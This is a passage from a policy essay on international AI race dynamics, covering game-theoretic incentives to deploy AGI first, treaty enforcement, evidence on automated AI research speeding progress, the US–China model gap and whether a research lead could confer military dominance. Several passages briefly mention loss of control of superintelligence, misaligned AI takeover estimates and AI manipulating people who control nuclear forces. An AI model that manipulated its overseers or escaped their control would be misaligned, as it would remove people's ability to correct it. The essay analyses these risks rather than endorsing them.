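Suppose that AGI costs 100 to build, is worth 200 and has a 90% chance of working safely, and that each state would lose 1,000 in a disaster. The state that deploys first can expect to lose 20, which is its expected gain of 180 minus 100 to build AGI and 100 in expected disaster losses. The other state can expect to lose 100. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy first and lose 20 than let the other do so and lose 100. If each state would lose 2,000 in a disaster, the expected losses rise to 120 and 200, but the advantage of going first is still 80 because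 the greater danger affects both states equally. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that waits may avoid the disaster altogether, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive.

Tan's calculation assumes that the rival will deploy if the state does not, and he applies it only to a race that is already under way. If an agreement could stop the rival, each state would compare a loss of 20 with no loss, and would hold back. With the same payoffs, the game would then be a stag hunt. Tan therefore shows that fear alone won't stop rivals once each expects the other to finish, but he doesn't refute the claim that rivals who share a danger should want a deal.

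One of his remedies is to share the benefits. In this example, guaranteeing the loser a third of them would remove the incentive to deploy until AGI was worth enough to cover the expected damage to both states. This probably would not work between states, because a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to share.

Fear can even speed up a race if each side thinks its own developers are safer, though they can't both be right. Suppose a state believes that its own AGI has a 90% chance of working safely and its rival's only 70%. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of damage, building AGI first reduces the expected damage by 200, twice the cost of building it. The state would then deploy even if AGI brought it no benefit. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the damage a disaster would do.

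A government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's may still favour a deal that stops both states. If an AGI is worth 200 to it, it expects to lose 20 if it builds and nothing if nobody does. But a government that thinks its own AGI is 99% safe largely rejects the premise that a race endangers the winner. It expects to gain 88 by building and will want to build even if its rival has stopped.

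A related argument holds that the safer side should race to gain time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a comfortable American lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend extra time on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first and the United States would use its lead for safety. In a close race, the United States would not have enough of a lead to slow down.

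### Accepting a high risk to avoid defeat

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of a rational state going ahead despite the danger. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States stops. It considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control, so it chooses the 10% risk.

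A government that thought extinction worse than defeat might choose differently. If Chinese developers also had a 10% chance of losing control, the United States would do better to stop once it considered extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as domination. The physicist Arthur Compton held an extreme version of this view. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity by burning up the atmosphere in the first atomic test.

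Leaders may not think like Compton. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says it is more likely that states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. That preference makes a government less willing to risk extinction, but it also makes losing a race less bad, so breaking a deal can become more tempting when the risk of disaster is low.

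In the American example, the government continues because there is a 20% chance that China will continue. If an agreement reduced that chance below 10%, the United States would do better to stop, even if it considered defeat as bad as extinction. The fear of defeat is therefore a good reason not to stop alone, and any agreement would have to make China's continuing unlikely enough to overcome that fear.

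### Gains that come before the danger

A limit on automated research might also forbid work that is still safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, two firms race until AI catches up with safety knowledge, and only then slow down. States that knew where the danger began could do the same, and would have little reason to accept an earlier limit. MIRI's claim concerns superintelligence, so it doesn't rule out a race to build weaker systems that might already bring military or economic gains.

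Scher answers that nobody knows where the danger begins. He compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it is sensible to brake early. For the same reason, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would ban both building superintelligence and work that materially advances AI towards it.

But states that don't know how far they can safely develop a technology may still go too far. In *Racing to Ruin*, disaster in effect strikes when technology crosses an unknown threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms that can see each other stop will develop the technology at least as far as a single firm would, and may go further because each firm's progress takes profit from the other.

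This is a serious difficulty for *The Manhattan Trap*, which treats the advantage and the danger as arriving together. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a sudden leap would give one state a decisive advantage, and that a sudden leap is also the hardest kind of progress to control. If automated research improves AI more gradually, a state could benefit for years before the danger became obvious. The argument then supports a limit close to superintelligence better than it supports an early limit on automated research.

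### A reckless outsider

Even if the United States and China agreed, another state might go ahead. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that one careless project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's restraint. Reckless states would catch up while careful ones slowed down, and researchers might move abroad to continue their work. Businesses in member states would complain about unfair competition and press their governments to leave the agreement. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

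The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it and North Korea did so after leaving. A treaty on superintelligence would have to hold without exception if MIRI is right that a single system could kill everyone.

MIRI's team replies that most outsiders could not build superintelligence without help from the agreement's members. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest details. A coalition that included China, the United States and their close allies could withhold chips from outsiders. It could also offer supervised access to computing power to those that joined, and impose sanctions on those that refused. If a dangerous project continued anyway, the members could sabotage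 it or, in the extreme case, destroy it.

This is a good reply as long as superintelligence needs many advanced chips. MIRI's team thinks a state with little computing power would need many years of research to build superintelligence without them, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make widely available hardware sufficient in the long run. The reply is also weaker for a state that already has the chips. The team concedes that such a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before anyone stopped it. Other members might then join the race. Stopping the state by force would risk the kind of war that the agreement was meant to avoid.

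Two great powers that fear losing control of AI therefore still have a reason to cooperate despite the threat from outsiders, and countering that threat is a task they share. But they would have to control other states as well as themselves.

### Unequal fears

The greatest difficulty is that the main rivals may disagree about the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) collects very different estimates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% if AI development proceeds at full speed. Another group, Samotsvety Forecasting, puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. The estimates cover different events and periods, which explains part of the gap.

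Such differences could change a government's policy. In the worked example of two states, a government that expected a 10% risk would prefer a race, while one that expected 75% would keep a deal if its rival did. The benefit of coordination also depends on the risk. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if the risk at full speed is 75%, but by only 21 points if it is 25%.

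Roussel and colleagues assume that both states see the same danger. They leave unequal beliefs to later work, but their formulas can still be used to work out the effects. In a winner-takes-all contest, an evenly matched state always races if it considers catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, and never races if it considers catastrophe more than 8.9 times as bad.

Suppose one state puts the figure at 5 and the other at 1. The less worried state races whatever happens. The more worried state would like a deal but can't get one, so it races too. If the more worried state put the figure at 10, it would hold back and let the other race alone. One state's fear doesn't restrain the other in either case. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem as the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors judge a danger independently, any of them can go ahead, and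 the least cautious one therefore decides for all.

Suppose instead that both states put the figure at 5. Each now wants to hold back if the other does, but it has to guess whether the other is equally afraid. The same formulas imply that each should hold back if it sees at least a 20% chance that its rival will. If both put the figure at 2, they need to be 79% confident, and at 8 they need only 3%. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that checks on compliance need not be close to perfect, but only for states that are already very afraid.

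Shared fear can therefore make an agreement desirable even when the fear is much too weak to make the agreement self-enforcing. An agreement holds without outside penalties only if both states strongly fear catastrophe and each knows that the other does. A state that doubts the other's fear may race in self-defence.

States will find it hard to prove their fear to each other, because a government that planned to cheat would also claim to be worried in order to get its rival to stop. Katzke and Futerman regard public promises as a weak form of commitment, and doubt that any realistic commitment could bind a state that thought its survival was at stake. They put more faith in inspection, which would show each side what the other was doing even if its motives remained unclear. The less afraid the two states are, the more they would have to rely on inspection.

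## Measurements: whether an early lead in automated research grows

How much a state gains by automating AI research first depends on whether its lead in capability stays constant or grows. Suppose two states improve their AI along the same path, with one three months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader's AI is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, because three months is half the doubling time. But if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, the leader's AI is about 6 times as capable at month 18 and about 15 times as capable at month 19. The table gives the leader's capability as a multiple of its rival's in both cases, and in a third case where progress slows.

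| Month | Every doubling takes 6 months | Each doubling takes 0.7 of the time before | Each doubling takes 1.3 times as long as the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| 19 | 1.4 | 14.8 | 1.2 |

The rival stays exactly three months behind in all three cases, so a lead can compound while the gap in months stays the same.

The shrinking doubling times add up to 20 months, so the calculation gives infinite capability at month 20. Some limit must stop the growth before then. If software can improve only 100-fold, for instance, the leader reaches that limit just after month 18, when its AI is about 6 times as capable as its rival's. The rival reaches the same limit three months later, which ends the lead. A compounding lead can be very large and still last only a few months, so its value depends on what the leader can do with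 it in that time.

Whether each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last depends on how much more work it needs. Suppose that AI does all the research and that AI twice as capable works twice as fast. If the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much work as the last, it takes 0.7 times as long. If it needs twice as much work, it takes the same time, and if it needs more, progress slows. A lead therefore compounds only if each improvement in research ability more than offsets the added difficulty of the next.

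### How much AI speeds up research work

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, as they would have without any AI. Respondents had to guess what they would have produced without AI, and there was no comparison group to check their guesses against. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

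Anthropic's typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

Anthropic also asks every new model to speed up the same small training program, which gives a cleaner comparison. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times. However, the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs will speed up far less.

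AI agents also did much better than people in the safety research project where they designed every experiment. The aim was to get a strong model to perform well under the supervision of a weaker one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But their method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

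The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The models can often improve on a bad decision, but choosing a research programme would require much more than that.

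In an OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. This shows that researchers find the tools worth using, but not how much faster they make discoveries.

Independent measurements have found smaller gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 METR study, which found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive. It also cites a 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure even though they too were judging themselves. METR has also used 5,305 transcripts of its staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to calculate an upper limit on the gains. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports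 signs of a speedup in the code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

All these studies measure parts of the research process, and speeding up one part leaves the others as slow as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project is only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding could not make it more than twice as fast. Anthropic already has this problem, since people there cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

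*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that the existing data, which come mainly from capability tests, may not show how much automation is really happening or whether it speeds up AI capabilities more than safety work. A state that fears losing control of its AI would want to know both.

### Whether the loop accelerates or stalls

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that fully automated research could start a runaway loop of software improvement without additional chips. They base this on historical evidence of how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms, which suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

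Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles to this acceleration. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing ideas often requires expensive experiments. In the example above, the seventh doubling takes only three weeks, so a developer who needed a months-long training run for each doubling could not keep up that pace. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made training and experiments more efficient, so both might keep getting faster as the loop continues.

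Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model what would happen next. They find that the outcome depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, how quickly the returns to further research diminish, and how far software is from its physical limits. The distance to those limits can determine how long a lead lasts, as in the example with a 100-fold ceiling. Both papers rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so neither independently confirms the other.

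Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for acceleration more exactly. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability. With staff and computing power unchanged, progress accelerates if a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of further gains by more than 1%. This requires a + b × c to exceed 1, where a is the direct effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones, b is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. A constant doubling time corresponds to a total of exactly 1, and the example in which each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before corresponds to about 1.5.

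In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. AI research differs because its product can do some of the research. The question is whether *b* × *c* is large enough to make up the shortfall.

To estimate this, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. On their figures, a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point.

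They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI coding tools had no clear benefit. If Anthropic's researchers did become four times as productive over that period, their productivity rose about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold increase. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times reported in METR's survey would amount to only 2% to 4% per point.

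Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was probably not yet sustaining itself, but they stress that its strength is rising and that the calculation is very rough. The result is also sensitive to how fast efficiency has been rising, which is uncertain. The calculation uses a threefold rise each year, but one estimate they list is tenfold. With the rest of their formula unchanged, a tenfold rise would lower the threshold to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes and efficiency is not, the threshold is higher than 15%.

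The overall trend in AI capability gives a more direct test. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first models trained to reason step by step appeared in September 2024. Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as growing exponentially with the index, so a straight line means a constant doubling time, and hence a lead that keeps its value.

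Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reviewed this evidence in August 2026. They found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but it was much less clear how much this would speed up AI progress. Epoch AI's tests then showed no recent acceleration, while Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new and steeper trend. Fist and Khan note that even full automation might only keep progress at its present rate. By 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer thought that recent updates, including METR's November assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, pointed to faster progress than people had expected (*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, 2026).

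Computing power could still slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. A million automated researchers would be of limited use if they had to share the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. In their main model, labour replaces computing power well enough that the loop could accelerate without more chips. But if progress depends on experiments as large as the leading training runs, a shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and research computing, and Cunningham and colleagues regard the results as inconclusive.

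Uneven progress could also make an acceleration short-lived. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for example, AI can at most double its speed. The parts of the work that AI cannot improve would also make up a growing share of the total cost. AI might become extremely good at optimising code, where it can check its answers automatically, but not at tasks without a clear right answer. A state could then have a compounding lead in algorithms without a matching lead in the abilities that matter elsewhere.

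The need for human judgement could also slow the loop. A scientist named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve, and that developers must check its work because it too often invents things that don't work. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from incremental work rather than rare insights, so a lab could speed up a lot even if people kept choosing the direction. This is a good reason to expect faster research, but the pace might not keep rising, because the people choosing the direction could become the bottleneck.

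Specialists disagree about how to interpret the same evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power (which combines chips and better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8%. A simple model by METR predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032, but this is a forecast of automation, not of how much research will speed up.

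A workshop report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or level off. It also warned that new data might not settle the question, because each side interprets the data using different assumptions about how research works. Governments may therefore have to decide on a limit before anyone knows whether an early lead would grow.

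### What shrinks a lead

A state that is behind does not have to repeat all of the leader's research. Tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish the capabilities that China builds with its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States. The derived capabilities come from smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, researchers who return home, and the use of American models in Chinese research. Another source is distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a better one. They think distillation deserves particular attention because its effect may be large and companies could act against it.

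Published research spreads knowledge legally. China produces the largest share of the world's AI publications, 23.2%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The same article reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States fell by 89%, which leaves more skilled researchers to work elsewhere. Some companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run and adapt the model.

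Theft can close a gap at once. Clymer and colleagues point out that someone who steals critical AI software can use it to build stronger systems without first assembling a skilled workforce. An ordinary stolen model soon falls behind newer ones, but one that can do AI research could keep improving after it is stolen. Automated research would thus make a lead both more valuable and more tempting to steal. The thief would still need enough computing power to run the research.

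Copying can greatly reduce a compounding lead without eliminating it. If copying cut the rival's lag in the accelerating example from three months to one, the leader's advantage at month 19 would be about 4 times instead of 15 times.

But some of these channels may narrow as research becomes more automated. Rivals can distil a model only if they can obtain its outputs, so a company could prevent them from distilling its best model by keeping it for its own research. Fist and Khan warn that automation could widen the gap between the models a leading company uses internally and those available to the public. They also want the United States to lengthen its lead by tightening chip controls, countering distillation and protecting model weights from theft. They argue that a longer lead would give the country more time and leverage to manage the risks.

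### The gap between American and Chinese models

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Estimates for 2026 vary with the tests used and how analysts convert scores into time.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and estimates of how far it trails the best American models depend heavily on the choice of tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated the gap at about eight months. DeepSeek's own test results imply about two months, although the company admitted to three to six, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

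CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. On a public test of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's private test of translating software into other programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but private tests are a sensible way to check whether a model has only become good at well-known tests.

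In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web interfaces. Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. In a test on 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so about 20 times on average.

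In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, and probably six. He considered this a smaller gap than before, but added that "the months are denser now". The trend in Epoch AI's index supports that remark: a seven-month lag amounts to about 8 points at the recent pace of 14 points a year, compared with only 3.5 at the 6 points a year seen in models without step-by-step reasoning.

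Several other measures suggest that the gap narrowed until the autumn. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that Chinese models were 6% behind in June, compared with 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. Such percentages can make a lead look smaller than it is. When one model scores 97% on a test and another 94%, they are only 3 points apart, but the weaker one makes twice as many mistakes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which found that the gap had almost completely closed, also reports growing doubts about the reliability of such tests.

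Estimates in months are easier to interpret. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that gives a similar figure for Chinese models.

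There are also signs that the gap is widening. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the average lag of open-weight models from all countries had grown slightly, from three months in the same organisation's October 2025 analysis to four since January 2026. CFR's article on DeepSeek suggested that the American lead might be growing because American companies were using AI to speed up development. At the end of November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

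These figures don't form a single series. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that companies release models at irregular intervals, so the gap depends on whether one compares individual releases or smooth trends. Edwards and Emberson's four-month lag, for example, corresponds to 8 points on the index, which is nearly seven months of progress at the average pace. The evidence therefore doesn't establish a lasting increase in the gap during 2026. It also doesn't rule out a compounding lead, because the estimates compare released models, while automated research takes place inside companies, often with unreleased ones.

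A widening gap would not prove that automated research caused it. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) attributes the American lead mainly to better access to computing power, which he expects China to work hard to match. To separate the two causes, one would have to compare laboratories that have similar computing power but automate their research to different degrees.

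The more important question for a limit on automated research, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue, is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models, it would slow down too, and the United States could pause with less fear of being overtaken. If China could continue at the same pace with its own chips and researchers, a seven-month lead would allow a pause of at most seven months before China caught up.

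## Strategic analysis: whether a research lead gives power over rival states

Even a research lead that keeps growing may not give a state power over its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that to gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept. Better hacking tools, weapons or factories would not be enough if the rival could still destroy the leader's cities.

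RAND (2026) describes competition over AI as a pentathlon of five related but distinct races. They include reaching AGI, gaining military power from AI and adopting it throughout the economy, so a state could win the research race and lose others. RAND also counts the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption against the benefits of AI. A state that rushed its best models into use might therefore gain less from them than a slower rival.

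### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a research lead would change the balance of power. In its first scenario, the United States tightens its controls on chips and stops Chinese companies from copying American models. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The company expects this advantage to compound as models do more of the research. It also expects the lead to deter aggression, attract allies and give the United States leverage in talks with Beijing, including talks on AI safety.

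In the second scenario, the controls stay loose and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than the United States, and the balance of power shifts in its favour despite its slightly weaker models. So even in Anthropic's own account, a research lead is not enough. The company also rejects the idea that one side will reach a point where it has won for good. Its scenarios support the claim that a lead is valuable, but not that it would be decisive. They also illustrate a policy that would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

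### From better models to military strength

Cyber operations are the fastest way to turn a better model into an advantage over a rival, because new software doesn't have to be manufactured. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can independently find software flaws and combine them into attacks. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure.

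The Firefox example also suggests how the advantage could fade, since defenders can use the same kind of model to repair their software. A rival that obtained an equivalent model a few months later could repair its own software, so the leader would have to use its advantage quickly.

The political scientist James Fearon considers what such an advantage could achieve in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He writes that a state might gain a great deal on the battlefield, at least for a short time, if it could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications. He doesn't know whether this is realistic, or whether a state could do it without alerting its enemy. He thinks that if both sides had similar AI, cyber operations might slightly favour peace,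 because neither could be confident that its own systems would work in an attack.

Better weapons could give a more lasting advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the main danger is the leader's ability to keep developing new weapons faster than anyone else. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might produce missile defences, drones and cyberweapons too quickly for its rivals to respond to each one. Anthropic likewise expects a government to deploy new abilities in targeting or drone swarm control within weeks rather than years.

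That speed is plausible for software that runs on drones an army already owns, but new hardware takes longer. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, production processes and soldiers who know how to use the drones. Each stage involves thousands of decisions by people whose aims conflict. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) recommends that the American military use AI to support large numbers of weapons, deception, decentralised command and resistance to cyberattack. Most of these require changes in training and organisation as well as better software.

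An early lead could still decide a limited war. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he expects AI to favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find them.

AI might also increase a state's industrial output so much that its economy outgrows those of all its rivals. Fearon suggests that the most important military effect of AI could be a much more efficient defence industry. Even these advantages would not allow a state to conquer a nuclear power. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. Economic superiority would give the leading state more power over states that have no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally.

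### Whether AI could disable nuclear forces

A state could escape nuclear retaliation by destroying its rival's weapons before the rival used them, or by building a nearly perfect defence. AI might help with both by finding submarines and mobile launchers, breaking into command systems and guiding interceptors. Hendrycks and Khoja think sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

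Fearon thinks neither method is likely to work against a state that takes sensible precautions. In a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, and could not rehearse this under real conditions. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, independently of the others, would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. With a 99.9% chance for each, there would still be a 10% chance that at least one survived.

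A cyberattack on command systems would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A state that feared missile defences could use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably or bombs smuggled into the enemy's country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

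Some of these precautions would take years, while a compounding lead might become large within months. But the attacker would also need time to build sensors, missiles and interceptors, so slow manufacturing protects the weaker state as long as its existing forces can survive the first new weapons. Fearon's argument is weaker if AI could manipulate the people who control those forces, and he admits he has no answer to that.

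Specialists disagree widely about whether a research lead would give a state power over its rivals. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates that a state that develops superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of then gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had spent time investigating the question replied that the chance was below 10%. Neither estimate is based on a test, and governments have no way to run one.

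### How quickly institutions can use better AI

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of the transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up the search for new drugs, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They also think AI is improving faster on easily checked tasks than on open-ended ones, and running a war or reorganising an industry is mostly open-ended.

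Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that adoption lags behind invention where safety matters. Armed forces have good reason to be cautious with systems that could fire on the wrong target or start a war. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller assumes that economies and militaries will need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely.

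If a research lead lasts seven months and adoption takes five years, the rival will have an equivalent model long before the leader has made full use of its own. Mueller thinks China might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to put it to better use. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, expect the gaps between major powers to be too short for the leader to reshape the international order.

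Others argue that superintelligence could remove these delays by planning factories, running tests and operating machines itself. Kapoor and colleagues criticise this view for ignoring organisations and regulation, though a government that feared defeat might set aside many of the rules. Slow adoption also hinders cyber operations less, because a small team could use a new model without reorganising an army. A short lead is therefore more likely to allow a damaging surprise attack than lasting control over another great power.

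If that is right, states that accepted a limit on automated research would give up less than the case for racing assumes. They would lose some early military and economic benefits, but probably not a chance to dominate the world. But they would also be less afraid of being dominated, which would weaken one of their reasons to sign an agreement.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

Even a state with no plans to attack may alarm its rivals if it is about to become much stronger. Fearon explained why in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys lives and wealth, so rational states should usually prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. In Delaney's summary, Fearon gives two main reasons they may still fight. They may have an incentive to misrepresent private information about their own strength, or they may be unable to commit to a settlement.

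Both problems affect AI. Satellites can reveal the size of a data centre, but not the algorithms that run in it. The commitment problem is harder to solve because a state that gains enough power can break earlier promises without fear of punishment. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a large shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other.

For example, suppose two states share benefits worth 100, of which 10 come before one of them automates its research and 90 come afterward. At present, each has an even chance of winning a war. The winner would take all the benefits, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting. War is therefore worth 40 to each, so both prefer an even split, which is worth 50.

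Once automated research has given the leader a decisive advantage, however, the leader can take all of the remaining 90. A rival that waits can get at most the first 10, so it does better to attack now. The leader would promise an even split to avoid the war, but it would have no reason to keep that promise later.

The rival doesn't have to be sure that the advantage will be decisive to attack. If it thinks the probability is p, and expects an even split otherwise, waiting is worth 50 − 40p. Attacking is worth 40, so it attacks if p is above 25%. If each side would lose 30 from war instead of 10, p has to be above 75%. If each would lose more than 40, the rival won't attack even if it is certain to be dominated. The losses from nuclear war would be far greater than that, which makes an all-out preventive war between nuclear powers unlikely. The rival might still expect small enough losses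 from a cyberattack on a few data centres to consider it worthwhile.

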